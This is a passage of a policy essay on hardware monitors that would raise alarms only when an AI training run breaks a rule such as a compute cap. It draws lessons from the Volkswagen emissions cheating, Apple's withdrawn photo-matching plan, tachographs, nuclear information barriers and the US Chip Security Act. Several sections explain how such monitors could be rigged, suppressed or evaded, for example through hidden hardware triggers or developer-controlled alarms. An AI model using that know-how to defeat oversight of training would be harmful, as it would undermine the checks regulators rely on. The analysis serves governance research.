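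At first only the driver receives the alarm. Many states also require regular inspections, where a technician reads the codes with a plug-in device. An owner could erase the codes beforehand, so the device also collects "readiness" flags, which show whether the system has finished testing each part since the last reset. A car with too many unfinished tests does not pass. This lets the inspector distinguish a car with no faults from one whose tests have not run. An AI monitor could send a similar list of completed checks without giving the results.

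The readiness flags don't help if the manufacturer cheats. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that ran the emissions controls in full during official tests but not in ordinary driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The American models dated back to 2009, and Volkswagen soon said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

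The cars' own diagnostics had not exposed the deception, and California's regulators had to investigate why. A likely reason is that such systems mainly check for failed parts, and these parts were working as Volkswagen had programmed them to. Volkswagen was responsible for both the emissions controls and the monitor, so it had no interest in a monitor that would expose the deception.

The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, who used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the emissions limit. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it recalled cars for a software update that left their emissions too high. It admitted the deception only after American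 regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

Volkswagen's excuses show how long a cheater can exploit the attribution problem, even when regulators have the suspect product in their own laboratory. The regulators finally succeeded because Volkswagen needed their permission to sell cars. Carmakers accept diagnostics because they need that same permission.

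A similar conflict of interest could arise in AI. Google designs the chips it trains its models on, so if those chips contained the monitor, Google would be building the device meant to detect its own violations. An outside supplier would reduce the problem, as would a second measurement that did not depend on the chip, such as one from the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a power cable.

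### Apple's plan to match images on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would calculate a hash of each photo and compare it with an encrypted list. Unlike the hash functions used in commitments, Apple's function, NeuralHash, is meant to give the same result when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

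The phone would then upload each photo with an encrypted record called a safety voucher. According to the technology blog Educated Guesswork, the phone could not determine which photos had matched. Apple's servers could remove the outer layer of encryption only from vouchers for matching photos. Apple could remove the inner layer and see which images had matched only if there were enough matches from the same account.

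Each matching voucher would contain one piece of the key to the inner layer. Combining the pieces is like drawing a line through points on a graph. Two points determine a straight line, but a more complicated curve can require 30, and someone with 29 learns nothing about the secret it encodes. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches for accounts below the threshold.

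Apple's plan was violation-only in what Apple could read, but the phone would send a voucher with every photo uploaded to iCloud, whether or not the photo was illegal. A user who blocked the vouchers would leave a visible gap, but could avoid the whole system by not uploading photos to iCloud.

### How Apple would have handled false alarms

Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matching images. In a statement quoted in *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold*, it promised that the threshold would always be high enough to keep the false-positive rate at one in a trillion for any given account. At that rate, a billion accounts would produce 0.001 false alarms on average.

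The low estimated rate of false alarms comes mostly from the threshold. If errors were independent, a person with an innocent library could average five false matches and have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30. But errors might cluster. Someone who took 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene could get 40 false matches from a single mistake. Apple's figure also came from its own tests and assumptions, and the company never launched the system, so nobody could check the rate in actual use.

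People might also create false matches on purpose. Within weeks of the announcement, outside researchers had produced unrelated images with the same NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork describes two further checks that Apple planned. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would apply a second, independent hash to reduced versions of the matching images. If they still matched, a person would look at them before Apple took action. An independent second check would likewise make AI alarms more reliable. Human review is harder to copy, because a reviewer can recognise an innocent holiday photo at a glance but would need to see a developer's secrets to judge an unusual training run.

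Apple's task was also simpler than an AI monitor's would be, because its system looked for copies of images that someone had already identified as illegal. A comparable AI monitor could look for copies of a banned model, but a forbidden training run produces a new model that isn't on any list yet.

### The objection that the rules could widen

The most damaging objection was that the list of images to match could include anything. Educated Guesswork points out that nothing in the technology was specific to child abuse, so Apple could equally have used it to find everyone who had copied a particular piece of digital art. A government could try to make Apple add political images to the list, and the phone's owner would not be able to tell.

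Apple responded by offering to let outsiders check some of its promises. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple details the ways its CSAM detection system is designed to prevent misuse*, the company would publish a hash of the encrypted list, which users could compare with the hash on their phones, and third parties could audit the system. Apple also said the list would include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted. The published hash would have let users check whether they all had the same list, but they would still have had to trust the auditors and the organisations about what was on it.

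Opposition continued despite these promises. *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021), from the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, warned of serious consequences for privacy. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, defended the decision by arguing, much as critics had, that scanning for one kind of content opens the way to mass surveillance.

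Rules can widen even in a well-regulated system, as they did for the tachograph. In 2020 the European Union added breaches of the maximum driving time to the data that officers can request remotely. Those data had previously focused on signs of manipulation. The EU also required newer devices to record border crossings and loading, partly to enforce rules on workers posted abroad. But these changes went through public legislation, so drivers and companies could read and contest them. The same amendment barred the European Commission from using its technical rules for smart tachographs to make them record additional data.

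For AI, the risk depends on what the monitor can observe. Someone who controls the rule on a FLOP counter can lower the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, but can't use the counter to find out what data a model was trained on. A monitor with full access to the workload could apply almost any rule. FlexHEG's designers want a general-purpose processor so that the rules can change as AI changes. Critics of Apple's plan objected to that kind of flexibility.

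Alarm-only reporting strengthens the objection, because a developer might discover a secret new rule only when someone accused it of a breach. Requiring the developer's consent to each update would reduce that risk, but the developer could then refuse an update that closed a loophole. Publishing the rules would also reduce the risk, but it would help cheaters.

### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

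An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but the measurements could reveal how to build one. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by taking the measurements inside a closed system, comparing them with criteria both sides have agreed on, and displaying only a simple result.

Inspectors can make the comparison in two ways. In the attribute approach, the system tests for properties a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object with measurements of a warhead the inspectors already trust, perhaps one they chose at random from a deployed missile. The template approach can give a result in minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the secret template safely.

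Kütt and Glaser review most of the systems in the table, including their own, in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019).

| System | Who built it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, US, from the late 1980s | Agreed properties, using gamma rays |
| AMS/IB | US laboratories, for talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Six properties of plutonium |
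| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories, US | Match with a trusted template |
| AVNG | A Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov | Presence, mass and type of plutonium |
| UK–Norway barrier | The two countries jointly, from 2007 | Type of plutonium |
| IBX II | Kütt and Glaser | Match with a trusted template |

Several of these instruments worked. US scientists used an AMS/IB system to measure a classified weapon component in front of a Russian delegation without revealing the readings. *AVNG system objectives and concept* describes the Russian system, which showed a red or green light for each of the three properties it checked, and reports a demonstration to American and Russian specialists in June 2009. Britain and Norway tested their device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy.

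An information barrier displays a result after every measurement, so it is closer to a signed verdict than to violation-only reporting. As with flexHEG's certificates, an honest owner wants the result reported, because a green light shows that the object is a genuine warhead.

### Why both sides want to check the device last

Either side could tamper with an information barrier. The host, which owns the warhead, could fit a hidden switch that produced a green light for a fake. The inspector could add a way to record the secret measurements. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Whoever goes second could tamper with the device after the other side has checked it.

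A better barrier also makes the result harder for the inspector to check. MacArthur and colleagues observe that hiding the measurements also hides the evidence the inspector needs to judge whether the result is true.

They propose that the two sides design the device together and build several copies. The host checks all of them. The inspector then picks one at random for the visit and takes at least one other copy home to dismantle. This way, neither side has to let the other be the last to examine the chosen device alone.

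Suppose there are ten copies of the device, and the inspector randomly picks one to use during the visit and five others to take home and dismantle. If the host rigs one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it, in which case all the copies taken home will be clean. If the host rigs five, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy rises to 50%, but the chance that all five copies taken home are then clean is less than 1%. This calculation assumes that dismantling a rigged copy will reveal the problem, which researchers have not been able to guarantee for modern electronics.

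### Why nobody can prove that a chip has no hidden flaw

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that almost 30 years of research had produced no viable, widely accepted system. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues still described authenticating such equipment as an open problem in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024).

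Ordinary testing can show that a device gives correct results for the inputs tested, but it can't rule out a hidden switch that responds to an untested one. If the trigger were a particular string of 64 bits, a tester would have about 18 billion billion possibilities to try. At a million tests a second, that would take more than 580,000 years.

Nobody can currently confirm that the chip contains no undeclared circuits, even by looking inside it. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that a modern barrier may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

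Some researchers have responded by making the electronics much simpler. Kütt and Glaser built IBX II around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with 208 billion in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit. The processor was designed in the 1970s, so its designers are unlikely to have planted a flaw in it for a weapons inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The computer could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

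Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit with no digital processing. It has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, discards the rest and displays the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw, potentially secret signal. In tests, the system distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

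The simpler circuit is easier to inspect, but the researchers acknowledge that someone could still substitute a bad part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out how to check the detector, its power supply or the cables, or how often inspectors should repeat their checks. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) instead protected the secret through the physics of the measurement, so the protection does not rely on electronics or software.

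Governments never adopted a barrier, and technical doubts were only part of the reason. The AMS/IB system supported the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA explored how to verify plutonium from weapons. Shea, a nuclear consultant, recalls that the project had made substantial progress when new American and Russian administrations declared it a success and abandoned it. According to Vavrek and colleagues, New START, a later US-Russian treaty, allowed only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The treaty expired in February 2026.

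Britain and Norway had an easier relationship than the United States and Russia, and they designed their information barrier together. Even so, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Scientists had used laboratory samples to estimate its false positive and false negative rates, but they still had to work out how to interpret a result for an object with unknown contents.

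### What would work for AI training

The tachograph's rule against automatic penalties would suit AI oversight well, because an alarm that only triggers an inspection can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. But the tachograph system depends on inspectors having the power to stop the vehicle and read its records. A national regulator could get similar powers over data centres through legislation. Between rival states, inspectors may have no right to enter the building, in which case an alarm would lead only to a dispute.

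The other systems also apply rules that change slowly. A plutonium sample either exceeds an agreed ratio or does not, and a kilogram of plutonium is no more dangerous than it was 30 years ago. A FLOP cap is just as exact, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. The authorities would therefore have to revise the cap repeatedly, and each revision would revive the dispute about widening.

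Regulators can also tolerate more undetected cheating in road transport than in AI training. A lorry driver who works an extra hour creates a limited risk, and officers can learn what cheating looks like from millions of other journeys. Frontier training runs are few, and one forbidden run could matter more than thousands of illegal lorry journeys, so errors that are tolerable in a tachograph could make an AI monitor useless.

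Large numbers of identical chips could give AI verifiers an advantage over nuclear inspectors. A host might need only one rigged barrier to pass off a fake warhead, but a developer would have to rig the monitors on thousands of chips to hide a frontier run. If a developer had rigged 10% of the monitors, inspectors who dismantled 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one rigged monitor. They would still have to recognise the flaw, so it would make sense to keep the monitor as simple as its task allows, even if the AI chip beside it is far too complex to inspect.

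Outsiders have fewer chances to test an AI data centre than a car. University researchers could get a Volkswagen and drive it on a public road, but a frontier data centre is private and may have no close equivalent elsewhere. A verifier could instead put its own meter on the building's electricity supply, like the one Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated. The developer would not have made that meter, but it would measure power rather than operations, so it could not show on its own that a run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

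## What chipmakers, developers and governments have accepted

No chipmaker, cloud company, AI developer or government appears to have taken a public position on violation-only monitoring of AI training, and there seems to be no public survey of what developers would accept. The indirect evidence mostly concerns whether companies will help officials track exported chips, though one case concerns a developer that showed outsiders a lot of internal data. A company that agreed to either might still refuse a device that monitors training runs and reports the illegal ones.

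### A duty to report missing chips

The closest thing to violation-only reporting in current US legislation is a rule in the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop smugglers from diverting AI chips to China. The bill concerns where a chip is, not what it computes. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced it in May 2025. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exporters to report promptly to the Commerce Department if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. An exporter that received no such information would not have had to report anything, even if the chip was missing.

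In June 2026 Huizenga offered a newer version, with a different trigger for reports, as an amendment, apparently to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let Commerce require a report whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A company could then stay silent only while it kept getting confirmation, which would solve much of the problem of interpreting silence. However, honest companies would sometimes have to report chips that were only broken or offline.

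The trigger also suits one of the methods the bill would allow, ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested, so a rule that required reports only after proof of diversion might rarely produce any.

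The table compares three versions of the bill. The middle one is the text the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip | Failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
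| Must Commerce require reports? | Yes | Yes | No, but it may |
| Deadline for the rule | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| May Commerce keep its own record of each chip's location and user? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Supporters emphasise how little the government would learn. According to *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The 2025 text has the same trigger for reporting. But Commerce could also build a register of every exported chip and make companies supply the information, as the last row of the table shows, so how much the government learned about honest companies would depend on whether officials used that power.

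The bill is also lenient about what counts as a security mechanism. Besides pings, Commerce could accept periodic inspections, or periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips. The statements are a form of self-reporting, which violation-only reporting is supposed to replace. Rehman makes the sound objection that if inspections come at regular intervals, a smuggler can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

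The June text does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. The act would therefore do little to bring about sealed processors like flexHEG's, and it would not affect a training run in an American data centre.

### Where the bill stands

The committee voted 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). House and Senate leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip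 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

The act was not yet law on 5 December. Negotiators expected to release the defence package within days, and the final wording of the reporting rule could differ from the June text.

If the act passes this month with the June deadlines, Commerce would have to propose regulations by about September 2027 and finish them by December 2027. It would have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and could take two more years before requiring any. Those assessments could also be useful for violation-only monitors, because Commerce would have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale.

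### The Clipper chip comparison

Critics call the bill a second Clipper chip, after the US government's encryption device with a back door meant to let officials decrypt private communications. CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks need only a software update, while the Clipper chip was new hardware, and that the software can't read data or observe workloads. It adds that companies would run the checks openly, whereas the Clipper programme was classified and used secret algorithms.

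These are good answers about location, but they would be much weaker in defence of a monitor for AI training. Most on-chip designs need new hardware, and any training monitor has to observe the workload to some extent, even if it only counts operations. The alarm also has to be outside the developer's control, or the developer could suppress it after breaking a rule. Only openness might carry over, since the monitor's designers could publish its code.

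CAIS Action Fund also maintains that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the June text provides only that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. That wording doesn't necessarily stop Commerce from choosing to require one.

Congress came closest to addressing training in the 2025 bill, which listed "workload verification methods" among the topics for Commerce to study, along with ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function. The June 2026 text mentions neither, although it still lets Commerce study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The amendment doesn't explain the change. The sponsors may have wanted to avoid a fight with industry, or simply to narrow the bill to smuggling. Supporters now argue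 for the bill partly by promising that it will leave workloads alone. CAIS Action Fund describes it as verifying "where chips are, not what they compute".

### Chipmakers

NVIDIA's slogan on chip security is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund quotes it along with NVIDIA's qualification that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". By that standard, an owner-run location check is acceptable. An alarm sent to a regulator against the owner's wishes is harder to reconcile with it, because the alarm's value depends on the user not controlling it.

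The industry's trade groups have been less accommodating. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, described the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade associations wanted companies to validate the technology on a global scale before any requirement took effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. It also points to working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100 chips. But prototypes do not show how often the checks would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips, so the associations' opposition included a reasonable request for testing.

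Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, gave a different account of NVIDIA's view, telling MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had privately accepted that they could carry out the measures. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so his account needs some caution.

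That account became easier to believe on 30 November, when NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as the single cluster in the earlier examples. The company will also keep checking in person that customers still have the chips it shipped them.

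Fleet Intelligence continuously monitors equipment, including its location, whether or not anyone has broken a rule, so it is not violation-only reporting. It also does not check whether a training run is lawful. But NVIDIA's decision shows that a chipmaker will make its customers accept monitoring under enough pressure. House investigators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than 11 hours the day after the announcement. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million lobbying against a bill of his that it now supported.

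Cost is a weak explanation for the industry's earlier resistance, since CAIS Action Fund describes the location check as a software update and NVIDIA gives Fleet Intelligence away. The trade groups' other argument was about sales. The Information Technology Industry Council warned that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive, presumably because foreign buyers might prefer chips that don't report to the US government. CAIS Action Fund replies that governments could allow more exports if they could verify where the chips went. Under the June text, Commerce may recommend looser export rules for countries that buy chips with the mechanisms.

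A training monitor would need a similar bargain, but it is less obvious what the seller would gain. A location check could let the seller into a market that export controls would otherwise close. A training monitor might do the same if exporters could use it to show that a foreign customer was not training a forbidden model. It would not open a new market among American developers, who can already buy the chips.

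### Cloud companies

The companies that will have to run Fleet Intelligence did not choose the requirement. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the tool was largely opt-in before the announcement. Its existing use therefore suggests that some operators will accept monitoring when it helps them run their own machines, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a monitor whose only purpose was to report them.

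The new requirement applies to a small part of the cloud industry. It leaves out American providers, and among foreign providers, NVIDIA's announcement mentions only neoclouds. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects the requirement to matter most for NVIDIA's partners in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

The American remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November also affects cloud companies outside the United States. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies from countries barred from buying them. To show that the rule does not apply, an operator has to know who its customers are and how much computing each one uses. This is closer to oversight of training than a location check is, but the operator can get the information from its billing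 records without a monitor in the chip.

The trade associations objected that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. The Chip Security Act would let these sites rely on inspections or company statements. A violation-only monitor at such a site would need its own outgoing link to send an alarm, and the operator would want proof that nothing else could use that link. Parts like Cankaya's one-way optical links might satisfy both sides, but no cloud company is known to have agreed to them.

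### AI developers

The leading AI laboratories have said little in public about hardware monitors. Anthropic's recommended threshold and the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed would both need a way to check compliance, but neither is an offer to install a monitor.

Developers' disclosures may be more informative. Anthropic voluntarily published information about the computing behind its 2026 Claude models, which is a rough version of what an alarm on a FLOP cap is designed to protect. If other developers are equally willing to disclose approximate totals, they have little reason to insist on an alarm instead of a regular signed verdict, which would give the verifier much better evidence. Precise figures for each model, or for a run still in progress, could be more sensitive.

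METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, is the best example of a developer sharing internal data with an outsider. METR used Anthropic's data to estimate how much the company's progress was speeding up. But in the published version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

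This arrangement is almost the reverse of violation-only reporting. METR learned far more than whether a violation had occurred, and the public saw only part of what it relied on. Anthropic seems to have cared more about who received the data than about how much one trusted recipient saw. A domestic regulator that could keep secrets might therefore get fuller access than is assumed in alarm-only designs, and would then need an alarm less.

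A single case deserves limited weight, and here Anthropic cooperated voluntarily with an evaluator it knew. METR had no power to fine the company or halt a training run, and a company might share much less with an authority that did. The case also gives no reason to think a developer would share such data with a foreign state. The redactions suggest it would not, because Anthropic withheld the evidence to keep it from competitors. The argument for sending out as little data as possible is strongest between rivals.

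### Governments

The United States has moved towards monitoring the chips it sells abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three export bills, wants the government to tag every chip that leaves the country so officials can tell where it goes. But chips in the United States are exempt, so Congress has not proposed even location monitoring for them.

China has objected to this kind of monitoring. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained back doors. A year later, when lawmakers moved to add the three export bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to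 global supply chains*).

If the Chinese authorities treat a chip that might reveal its location as a security risk, they are unlikely to welcome an American chip that monitors training and can send messages on its own. Assuring them that it sends only alarms would not help much, because they would have to trust what American companies said was in the chip. This is a reason to prefer monitors outside the chip, which each side could build for itself.

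Still, both Chinese complaints were about measures that the United States planned to impose alone. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would get similar evidence about American data centres. No government appears to have publicly offered such an exchange for AI training, so China's rejection of one-sided tracking is poor evidence of how it would respond to an offer. There is also little evidence of how the United States would respond, because it has never had to decide whether to let a foreign verifier receive alarms from an American laboratory.

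Smuggling also weakens the case for monitoring declared chips only. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. If all of them ran in one place at the speed used in the earlier examples, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 21 days. A state negotiating over alarms would want to know about such chips first. The location records that the Chip Security Act permits could help, but only for chips that the United States exported after the rules took effect and that had not yet been diverted.

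### How much extra cost buyers might accept

A few people have guessed how much buyers would pay for verification. FlexHEG's designers have suggested an extra cost of 1% to 2% under ordinary conditions, 5% if the law required the hardware and 20% if it had high-level support. Cankaya's limits of 10% and ideally 1% are in a similar range. CAIS Action Fund's valuation of the smuggled chips works out at $36,000 to $50,000 each. At $40,000 each, the 100,000 chips in the earlier examples would cost $4 billion, and the guessed percentages would add the following amounts.

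| Who made the guess | Condition | Tolerable extra cost | For 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG's designers | Ordinary conditions | 1–2% | $40–80 million |
| FlexHEG's designers | Required by law | 5% | $200 million |
| FlexHEG's designers | High-level support | 20% | $800 million |
| Cankaya | Upper limit | Below 10% | Under $400 million |
| Cankaya | Ideal | Below 1% | Under $40 million |

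These judgements come from people who design such systems, and no buyer has confirmed them. They are most useful for showing how easily a monitor could exceed its budget. The largest performance loss NVIDIA measured for confidential computing was 7.5%. A monitor that slowed training by that much would cost more than the 5% that flexHEG's designers thought companies might bear if the law required it, even if the hardware were free.

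The designs that look cheapest on paper may not be the cheapest to run, because the budget must also cover false alarms, guards and inspectors. At $4.8 million a day, a little over eight days of mistaken pauses would use up the whole $40 million. The cost of guards and inspectors depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

The gap between the 1% and the 20% in the table implies that acceptance depends more on law and politics than on engineering. NVIDIA's behaviour fits this, since it made its free tool compulsory for some customers only after months of political trouble over smuggling.

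### Whether demand for private AI would pay for it

Gloria Z doubts that governments can make companies add expensive auditing quickly and would rather build auditing on private AI services, which already make money. The apps for these services check attestation much as an auditor would, so regulators could write a checklist for existing systems instead of persuading companies to install separate ones. Tencent also offers confidential virtual machines, so at least one large Chinese cloud company has a commercial reason to work on similar technology.

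A company that sells private AI also has to solve two awkward problems to keep its customers, and a verifier would benefit from the solutions. Large models don't fit in a single protected area, and developers want outsiders to check their software without learning how it works.

I think the argument holds for the general-purpose parts of a monitor (the keys, the isolation and the attestation) but is much weaker for the rest. Customers of private AI pay to keep the operator from seeing their conversations with a finished model. Training happens earlier, on the developer's own machines, and no customer pays to find out whether a run passed 10²⁶ FLOP. So private demand would not fund the operation counter, the rule or the alarm channel.

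Customers might object to a monitor even if it reports only violations. A provider that promises that nothing leaves the server will find its service harder to sell if the server contains a device that can contact the government. The provider could train and serve on separate machines and monitor only the training machines. But a verifier would then need evidence that nobody was training on the private servers, and the servers' privacy protections would make that evidence harder to get.

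### The fear of wider surveillance

Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy, whether AI governance is the real reason or a pretext, one of the worst ways such governance could fail. Apple's plan to match images on phones, since withdrawn, raised the same concern. The short history of chip tracking gives some evidence of how likely a limited system is to grow.

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. By November 2026, it was compulsory for some customers and was used in government audits. This required NVIDIA to change only the terms on which it supplied chips, not the software.

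Some supporters of the Chip Security Act already want more than the bill would provide. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. Depending on the details, the government could then decide whether a chip may run, in addition to knowing where it is. Rehman wants the register of chip locations to be mandatory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. Both are open about their aims, and a complete register would help with the problem of undeclared chips. But both proposals would use an anti-smuggling system for other purposes.

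The evidence is mixed. Between 2025 and 2026, Huizenga's bill lost its reference to workload verification and gained language about kill switches and the cybersecurity of the chips. These changes narrowed the proposal, and they were made in public, where industry could argue for them. CAIS Action Fund also fairly points out that companies already collect data far more revealing than a chip's rough location. The power readings that operators routinely take could show when a developer is training a model.

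That last point supports the critics as much as it answers them, because if revealing data already exists, a government can extend its oversight by asking for the data, without installing anything. An alarm-only monitor could limit what officials could later demand, while preserving evidence for a dispute, by keeping its readings encrypted on site and deleting them after a short time unless an alarm occurred. The EU has a similar deletion rule for tachograph data read at the roadside.
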